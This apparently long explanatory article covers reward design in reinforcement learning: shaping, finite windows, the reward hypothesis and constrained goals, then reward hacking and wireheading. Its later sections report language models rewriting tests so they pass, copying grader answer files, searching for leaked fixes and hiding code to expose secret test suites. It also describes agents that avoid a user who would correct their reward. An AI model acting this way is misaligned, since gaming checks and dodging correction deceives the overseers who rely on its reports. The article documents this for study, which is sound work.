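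AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to learn how its environment works, and it learns only from histories in which it survived. Each risk it survives makes it more confident that the environment is safe. Martin and colleagues show that its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual course tends to zero, even if the true chance does not. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Because AIXI can't learn from a fatal action, a tripwire would depend on what it infers about actions it hasn't tried. The researchers caution that agents people can build may behave differently from these idealised ones.

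### Loops that pay

An agent can also go in circles to prolong a run in which positive feedback outweighs negative. This may happen with *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds feedback for intermediate progress so that the agent learns faster. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm describe rewarding a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

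*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), reduces the problem to a cyclist moving along four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions, forwards or backwards, gives −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. Riding straight to the goal from the first position therefore returns −3 + 100 = 97. Suppose the designer adds 3 to each forward move between positions. A forward move then gives +2 and a backward move gives −1, so each round trip adds 1. With no time limit and no discounting, the cyclist's return grows without limit if it keeps making round trips and never enters the goal. With a ten-step window, the cyclist does best by making three round trips and then riding to the goal, which returns 109, compared with 106 for riding straight there.

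Lecture slides on shaping from Brown University (2024) give a similar example of a robot footballer. Its designer wants it to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball, but the rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this kind to the form of the added feedback and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might represent how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives the extra feedback

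F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, or 1 if there is no discounting. The agent gains potential when it advances and loses it when it retreats. If Klassen's four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back gives −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip now costs 2, exactly as it did before shaping.

The method works because most of the potentials cancel. Each intermediate state adds its potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a run of N steps, the extra feedback comes to

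γ^N Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The potential of the first state is the same for every policy, so it can't affect the choice between them. The other term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that some moves around a loop can still give positive extra feedback, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

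Ng and colleagues also proved that added feedback without this form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by describing every change to the feedback that preserves optimal policies.

### The last state of a finite run

In a finite run, the potential of the last state does not disappear, and it depends on where the agent chose to go. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which it reverses a choice. An agent in a state with potential 0 can end the run in either of two ways:

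| End state | Original reward | Potential | Shaped reward with γ = 1 | Shaped reward if final potential is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| g2 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 100 |

The agent should end in g2, but with the potentials shown it ends in g1. This happens whenever γ is above 10/99. Grześ had suggested removing the extra feedback from the last move, but later showed that this fails because the same difference in potential can arise one step before the end. He instead sets the potential of the last state to zero, so that the final move subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up.

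The potential must be zero in any state where a run stops, even if a time limit cuts the run off. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. For an agent with a fixed-end window, the potential must therefore be zero wherever the agent is when the window closes. Klassen's cyclist has collected 9 in extra feedback when it reaches the fourth position, and it must lose all 9 if time runs out before it reaches the goal.

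The condition preserves the designer's original ranking of policies but removes some useful guidance. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks that give a reward only at the goal. With a final potential of zero, every run that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. The paper suggests that a designer might give up the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy for faster learning.

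Müller and Kudenko use potentials to explain why adding a constant can alter an agent's choices. Adding c to every step has the same effect as giving every state, including the last, a potential of c/(γ − 1). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −10, and each move adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. The last state's potential should be 0 to keep choices unchanged, but here it is −10. If it were 0, the final move would add 10, the discounted value of receiving 1 at every step forever, so the agent would lose none of the added reward by ending the run.

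### One bad moment against many good ones

Netting also allows a long series of small gains to outweigh a serious harm. Suppose the cleaning robot loses 50 points for knocking over a vase, but doing so opens a route that earns 1 extra point at every later step. The robot loses 10 points overall if 40 steps remain, but gains 10 if 60 remain. A robot with a longer window will therefore accept greater harm.

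Discounting limits the total value of the extra points. With γ = 0.9, an extra point at every step for ever is worth only 10, so breaking the vase is not justified however long the run. With γ = 0.99, the same gain is worth up to 100, and the robot should break the vase.

The total also doesn't depend on how the bad feedback is distributed. One loss of 50 counts the same as fifty losses of 1, although a household might barely notice fifty light bumps. The agent maximises an average, so a small chance of a large loss can count the same as a small certain loss. A 1 per cent chance of breaking the vase lowers that average by half a point, less than the robot gains from one clean patch.

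A designer could make the penalty so large that nothing can offset it. If ordinary feedback lies between 0 and 1 and the window is 1,000 steps long, any penalty above 1,000 is enough. But with a penalty of 100,000, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident lowers the expected sum by 100 points. If cleaning the living room carries that risk, the robot should leave it unless it expects to clean more than 100 patches there. If every movement is slightly risky, it may do best to stay in its dock or quit. Satiating rewards, which limit the positive side of the sum, would also restrict how much harm the robot could offset.

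Compensation is sometimes reasonable, since most people would accept a small scratch on a skirting board for a year of clean floors. It becomes a problem when the designer thinks no amount of cleaning could justify the harm, because no finite penalty can rule out that trade for every window and every level of risk.

### Which preferences a sum can express

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues consider a person's preferences between *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a cumulative sum of one number per step can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

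| Condition | What it requires | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring kitchen to hall, hall to study and study to kitchen |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | Some limits on average harm |
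| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of a fire, whatever the gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step | Wanting the second action to differ from the first |

If preferences meet all five conditions, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

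u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here r(t) is the feedback for the step, and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the discount on everything after that step. The empty history has a value of 0.

For a plain sum, γ(t) must equal 1 at every step. If one morning's cleaning is better than another by some amount, it must still be better by the same amount when an identical bump comes before both. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an equivalent condition additivity in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). They show that preferences can meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and depend on the past only through the current state, without being additive. Representing such preferences may require a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

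The theorem also shows why the zero point matters. In ordinary expected utility theory, adding a constant to the value of every outcome does not change the preferences. Bowling and colleagues fix the value of the empty history at zero, so the designer can rescale the step-by-step feedback but not shift it. Adding 1 to each step's feedback, or subtracting 2, would contradict a designer's preference for finishing over stalling and quitting.

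Continuity bears most directly on compensation. Suppose a designer prefers a very clean flat to a fairly clean one, and prefers either to a fire. Continuity then requires the designer to accept some nonzero chance of a fire, though it may be extremely small, to get the very clean flat rather than the fairly clean one. If the designer would accept no such chance, no sum of feedback can represent their preferences.

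A designer can sometimes repair violations of the fifth condition more easily, by recording more in the state. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its goal penalises variation in the total heavily enough, it should choose the number it did not receive. It can do this only if its state includes the earlier number, so the designer can fix the problem by adding that number to the state.

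Researchers disagree about how much these conditions restrict the goals a designer can set. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats them as a real limitation, because a single number can represent only goals whose parts are all comparable on a common scale. It recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem establishes only that a suitable reward function exists. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient method for constructing it from the preferences, but the designer must know what they are. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) observes that the correct reward function is rarely clear in practice.

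### Keeping harm separate

One alternative is to leave harm out of the return and put a limit on it. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises the expected sum of one kind of feedback while keeping the expected sum of another within a set bound. Suppose the cleaning robot may have no more than one expected bump per morning and has three options:

| Option | Expected clean patches | Expected bumps |
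|---|---|---|
| Clean the living room | 5 | 1 |
| Clean the nursery | 9 | 2 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 |

The robot should clean the living room. It may not clean the nursery, even if the nursery offered 9,000 clean patches, because under the limit clean patches cannot make up for expected bumps beyond one.

The limit can make the robot's choice depend on a coin toss that changes nothing about either room. Suppose the household will toss a coin and, if it lands heads, keep the robot in its dock, but the robot must choose a room before the toss. The living room then gives 2.5 expected patches and 0.5 expected bumps, and the nursery gives 4.5 expected patches and one expected bump. Both are within the limit, so the robot should choose the nursery. Without the toss, it would choose the living room, so its choices violate independence. If the coin lands tails and the robot applies the same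 limit afresh, it will switch back to the living room, so its plans are no longer time-consistent.

A penalty can't reproduce this behaviour. If each bump subtracts w points, the robot prefers the living room only when w is between 4 and 5. The coin halves the returns from both rooms without changing their order, so the robot would still choose the living room. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate independence and continuity. They also cite Csaba Szepesvári's result that it is generally impossible to solve constrained problems by converting them into ordinary ones with a single reward.

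The robot no longer trades bumps for clean patches, but because the limit applies to an average, it can still offset bumps on one morning with a lack of them on another. A limit of zero expected harm would prevent this too, but it would rule out every action with any risk. The limit also covers only the harm that the bumper registers, so the robot can still exploit flaws in the measurement.

Another design gives the agent separate totals for benefit and harm. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They cite Miura (2022), who showed that rewards with several components can express strictly more goals than a single number can, but note that the extra goals violate at least one of the five conditions.

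The designer still needs a rule for choosing when the totals conflict. One rule ranks options by harm first and uses benefit only to break ties. Benefit can then never make up for harm, but the robot in the example above would never leave its dock, because staying there causes no bumps. Adding the two totals with a weight on harm would allow the robot to clean, but enough clean patches could then outweigh any harm.

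## Reward hacking, or high feedback without the intended result

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that played a boat-racing game. Instead of following the track, it steered its boat in circles and collected power-ups. The game counted the power-ups correctly, but collecting them was not the same as racing. Language models have since replaced game-playing agents as the main worry, but the case remains the standard example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets high feedback without the outcome its designer intended.

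The cleaning robot can use a similar hack. It can park in front of one clean tile and collect a point at every step, twice what it earns by wiping the open floor.

### Hacking, error and tampering

A bad outcome alone doesn't show that an agent has hacked its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) make hacks easier to distinguish from other bad outcomes by using small grid worlds with two scores: an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. In a hack, the observed reward is high and the hidden reward is low.

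An ordinary mistake, unlike reward hacking, usually lowers both the feedback and performance on the intended task. In one of the grids, small language models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Reaching either one ends the episode, and each step loses the agent a point, so drowning early gave a better return than wandering until time ran out. Feedback and intended performance are scored identically in this grid, and both scores were poor. Poor generalisation also tends to lower both. An agent that has learned a safe route on one map but walks into lava on another gets less feedback and fails at its task.

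The scores don't show why an agent behaved as it did. In a grid that tests whether agents avoid being shut down, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden reward of 41.27 and an observed reward of −1.64. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect, although its scores look like those of a model that puts safety before reward.

In *tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that produces the feedback. A robot is tampering if it sticks a photograph of a clean floor over its camera lens, but not if it parks in front of a clean tile, because the camera still works as built. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They note that the boundary is imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise interference with the sensor if the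 state records what happens to it. Many experimenters also use one name for tampering and other reward hacking, and some of the figures below mix the two.

### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. The feedback is a *proxy* for what the designer wants, so each policy π has a proxy return and a true return. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

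J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable. The definition covers every possible improvement in the proxy return, not only the best policy, because training often stops before the optimum and passes through policies that are hard to predict.

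Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the household. Feedback for only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of them, so ignoring it can't make the robot prefer a less valuable set of rooms. If the feedback covers only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot then prefers cleaning the attic, worth 1, to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

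Ignoring differences in importance can cause the same problem. Giving the robot one point per room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot still prefers the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to the kitchen alone, because two rooms earn two points and the kitchen earns one.

A case with three policies shows how much the set of policies matters. Suppose the household wants as many clean rooms as possible, but the robot gets one point if all three rooms are clean at the end of the morning and none otherwise.

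| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean three rooms | 3 | 1 |
| B: clean two rooms | 2 | 0 |
| C: clean one room | 1 | 0 |

If the robot can follow only these policies, the pair is unhackable. B and C have the same proxy return, but no worse policy has a higher proxy return than a better one. If the robot can also randomise, it could follow A on a quarter of mornings and C on the rest. Its expected true return would then be 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, and its expected proxy return would be 0.25. Switching from B to this mixture raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1.5.

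The designer could try giving partial credit b for two clean rooms. A mixture that follows A with probability p, and C otherwise, has a proxy return of p and a true return of 1 + 2p, so its true return equals B's when p = 1/2. If b is less than 1/2, any p between b and 1/2 gives the mixture a higher proxy return than B but a lower true return. If b is more than 1/2, any p between 1/2 and b gives the mixture a lower proxy return than B but a higher true return. Only b = 1/2 avoids both errors, and the proxy is then the true return on a different scale.

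Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The mixing argument works for an agent that chooses a policy at random once, at the start. For agents that randomise afresh at each step, the proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies with nearly the best proxy return, or to nearly deterministic policies.

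However, if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This includes the set of all policies that never randomise. The designer still has to find the proxy, and natural simplifications often fail, as in the attic example.

The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies the proxy undervalues are ones the agent would never find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change.

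*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. The all-or-nothing proxy for three clean rooms would not be hackable under this definition, because the policy that maximises it cleans the whole house. But a robot whose training stopped at the random mixture would clean fewer rooms than one that reliably cleaned two.

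### Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise for it. Feedback tends to become a worse guide in the same way as an agent gets better at finding ways to increase it. Suppose the robot has 20 steps. Wiping carelessly cleans 5 patches and earns 5 points, wiping carefully cleans 8 and earns 8, and parking in front of a clean tile cleans nothing and earns 20. While the robot knows only the two ways of wiping, learning to wipe carefully increases its feedback and leaves the floor cleaner. Once it discovers parking, its feedback rises from 8 to 20 and it stops cleaning.

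Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provided early systematic evidence of reward hacking in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained agents whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, and measured both the proxy return and the true return. In five of the nine cases, the true return fell as the agents got larger. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

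One of the sudden changes happened where a side road joins a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys and used the average speed of all cars as the proxy. Smaller networks learned to let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway kept moving. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the waiting cars never arrived. Watching only the smaller networks would have given the designer little warning of this.

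The kind of flaw in the proxy seemed to matter, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule. The true reward fell in only one of the four cases in which the proxy measured the right things but weighted them wrongly. It fell in three of the four cases in which the proxy measured a different quantity, such as speed instead of journey time, and in the single case in which the proxy monitored only part of the road.

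Pan and colleagues found similar effects when they strengthened agents in other ways. In Riverraid, when the proxy underweighted smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, giving agents finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. But when the proxy in Riverraid rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, larger agents generally survived longer and scored more points in the actual game.

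Recent training runs on language models show the same divergence. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 training steps. The true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the training data and reached 0 after two.

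Deng and colleagues slowed the decline by restricting how training could change the model. They trained it briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved, and then allowed reinforcement learning to change the parameters only along those directions. With this restriction, the true reward after two passes was between 0.510 and 0.529. They describe the study as preliminary, and the method requires clean examples.

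### The boat race as a text game

Çağatan and Zhao rebuilt the boat race in text for language models, adapting a set of grid worlds from 2017. The boat moves around a small circuit and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also step onto an arrow and back off it repeatedly. The observed reward counts the points, and the hidden reward measures progress around the circuit. Episodes last 50 steps. The prompts show the grid and the available actions but not the objective, because Çağatan and Zhao wanted the models to explore instead of recalling a familiar test.

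They first tested large models without training them on the game. In one episode, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells from about step 36, and continued even though its reasoning included a description of the oscillation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

| Model | Average observed reward | Average hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
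| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's loop reward hacking, but the model's averages don't fit the definition well. Its observed reward was lower than its hidden reward, and much lower than the observed reward of the model that completed laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct did badly on both measures. Telling it the goal closed about half the gap in hidden reward between it and the Thinking version, so much of its failure may have come from not knowing the task. Another grid gives a clearer case, with a short cut that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, and received an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39.

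The training experiments are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, all of them did poorly and showed no comparable gap between the observed and hidden rewards. After training on the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had both learned to step back and forth on one arrow, which earned each an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

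The training algorithm samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Going back and forth is easy to find and is rewarded immediately, but none of the sampled attempts completed a lap, so the algorithm had no laps to reinforce. Even if one had, the incentive to switch might have been weak. Going back and forth earned an observed reward of about 22, close to the 24.07 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps, although the two behaviours were almost 50 points apart in hidden reward.

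Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies on the short-cut grid. Judging individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference, and neither did showing the model ten past steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the hack. A small bonus for randomness in the model's output had no effect on the hacks, and a large one made the output incoherent. The failure persisted at every model size, although budget limits forced them to stop the largest model's runs on the boat race and the short-cut grid before learning had fully settled.

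### Rewriting the tests

Models can also score on programming tasks without solving them. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied how this behaviour develops as two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, train on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Wu and Tang gave the models permission to overwrite the function that ran the tests but never prompted them to do so. Overwriting that function is tampering in the sense used here, though Wu and Tang call it reward hacking.

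Both models went through three phases, and the pattern recurred with five different random seeds:

1. For roughly the first 10 training steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but most failed. The models wrote new tests that their own programs could not pass.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded.
3. After that, they returned to rewriting the tests. This time they replaced the checks with statements that merely printed something, so any program passed.

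Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest work earned so little reward. When they tested this with easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. Wu and Tang also capped the number of correct solutions that could influence each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the cap was lower. This second experiment supports their explanation better than a comparison of easy and hard problems would, because it directly changed how much reward honest work could earn.

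Their remedy uses the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In each pair, one sentence expressed a wish to take an illegitimate shortcut and the other a wish to do the job properly. They averaged the difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut direction". During training, they scored each attempt by how far its activations lay along this direction, and cut the reward of attempts with above-average scores before the algorithm compared the attempts.

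| Training condition | Hacking rate, Phi-4-mini | Hacking rate, Llama-3.2-3B | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini | Problems solved, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a separate AI judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut direction | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang measured hacking while the models could rewrite the tests, and problem-solving with the tests locked. The remedy restored most of the lost skill. Models that had never had access to the tests solved 15.2% and 6.8% of the problems. The treated models still hacked in between a seventh and a quarter of cases. A general-purpose judge worked almost as well as the remedy. Wu and Tang acknowledge that locking the test file is simpler, but they gave the models access to study how hacking develops. The hacking rates therefore do not estimate how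 often models hack in ordinary use.

### How often current models do it

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on office-like tasks that had an honest solution and an unintended shortcut. In one task, a model has to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two commands. Thaman also counts tampering, such as editing the code that checks the work, as reward hacking.

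Exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9%. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median number of commands in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23, and exploit rates rose for every model.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
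| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

A rise in one model with a rate near zero could be chance, but a rise in all 13 is hard to explain that way. The increase also fits Wu and Tang's finding that models turn to hacking when honest reward is scarce.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. The developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero hacks more, which suggests that training on reward increases hacking. However, other parts of their later training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

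Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting file access, protecting the grader and checking each step more strictly. Models still completed about as many tasks. These measures block the shortcuts that current models find, but a more capable model might find others.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) covers newer models and longer tasks, reporting 1,300 attempts at very long software projects. The agent took an action that looked like an exploit in 13.8% of attempts, and submitted work containing a clear exploit in 10.2%. The rate of submitted exploits was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The checks caught all 132 submitted exploits that the audit identified, so none earned any reward.

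For *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) chose 20 repairs to large open-source programs for their difficulty. He ran eight models three times on each, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. He had removed the real repairs from the programs' stored history and cut off the network, but nearly all the models still searched for them. Some looked through later versions, some inspected the version-control system's raw storage, and some searched the entire disk. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the task looked like a benchmark and that the answer might still be in the repository.

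Most of this searching happened on the harder problems, and none happened on two of the easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui judged to be cheating. The results don't give a general rate, since Gui picked tasks likely to provoke the behaviour and did not test OpenAI's models. The line between cheating and ordinary engineering is also uncertain. Gui reclassifies some searches of installed packages as legitimate, because one of the tasks was to fix a build failure. He believes the models learned to search for answers during training, in environments that leaked them, but he did not train any models to test this.

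Hacking can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR based its estimate on the model's results on more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

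METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

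| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

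These studies show that when current models face hard tasks with shortcuts, hacking is common in some and rare in others. They don't give a single overall rate, because Thaman counts exploits whether or not they succeed, Gui counts searches that could not succeed, and METR's post gives no percentage.

### What a finite window changes

A finite window rules out hacks that take too long to earn more than the intended behaviour. Suppose the cleaning robot's maker stops the parking trick by giving a point only for clean patches the robot has not seen that morning. The robot could still spend eight steps dragging a white sheet over the dusty floor, then roll across it and register a new "clean" patch at every step. Over a window of H steps, this earns H − 8 points, while wiping the floor earns H/2, so the hack earns more only if H is greater than 16.

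The robot should therefore drag the sheet out only if more than 16 steps remain in a fixed-end window, and it never has a reason to do so with a sliding window of 16 steps or fewer. MONA, a training method that shortens how far ahead an agent's feedback reaches, uses the same principle against hacks that take several steps to set up.

Shortening the window doesn't prevent hacks that earn points immediately. Before the maker changed the rule, parking in front of a clean tile earned H points over any window, compared with about H/2 for wiping, so parking was the robot's best choice even when it looked only one step ahead. Similarly, the boat that goes back and forth over an arrow collects points every second step.

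A short window can make hacking more attractive by excluding the reward for honest work. In Thaman's log task, the honest solution takes about eight commands and copying the grader's answers takes two. If an agent counts only the reward from the next five commands, copying is the only option that appears to earn anything. With a window of eight or more, both earn the same reward, and an agent maximising a plain sum has no reason to prefer copying unless it can use the time saved to earn more.

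Thaman's experiment on longer tasks varied the length of the job, not how far ahead the models' feedback counted, so it doesn't show whether longer windows encourage hacking. He linked up to seven tasks in a chain, each using the results of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task being the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see. Longer chains also contain more work and more opportunities to cheat.

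Pan and colleagues use the term "error of scope" for a proxy that measures only part of the relevant time or space. Their example is a city that monitors speed only on its motorways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A finite window has the same flaw if the designer cares about what happens after it ends, as when the robot leaves its mop dirty in the last steps.

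## Wireheading, or taking control of the feedback

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and let the animals switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats soon pressed it compulsively. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) recount in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the rats even forgot to eat and sleep. The science fiction writer Larry Niven later wrote about "wireheads", people who stimulate their own pleasure centres in the same way. In artificial intelligence, *wireheading* means tampering with the feedback. The cleaning robot would be wireheading if it broke into its own scoring program and set the feedback for every step to +1.

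### Tampering with the scoring and with its input

The robot could interfere with either the program that computes its feedback or the camera picture the program receives. Everitt and colleagues call it *reward function tampering* when an agent improperly changes the program, its output, or the way people correct it. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. The language models that overwrote their test function in Wu and Tang's experiments did the same kind of thing. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to write its own updates.

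In *input tampering*, the program is unchanged but receives false information, as with the photograph over the robot's lens. A self-driving car would do the same if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, then stopped driving.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area. At each step, the intended feedback is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in that area.

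Two added tiles make function tampering possible by controlling how much a rock and a diamond are worth. Each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both values to what the user intends. The values start out reversed, and the designer expects the agent to pass the user and have them corrected.

| Scoring | Value of a rock | Value of a diamond | Feedback per step for one diamond and one rock in the goal area |
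|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| After a visit to the user | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| After the agent flips the diamond value itself | +1 | +1 | 2 |

The optimal policy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to set both values to +1 and then collect everything. It must avoid the user, because a visit would make the rocks reduce its reward.

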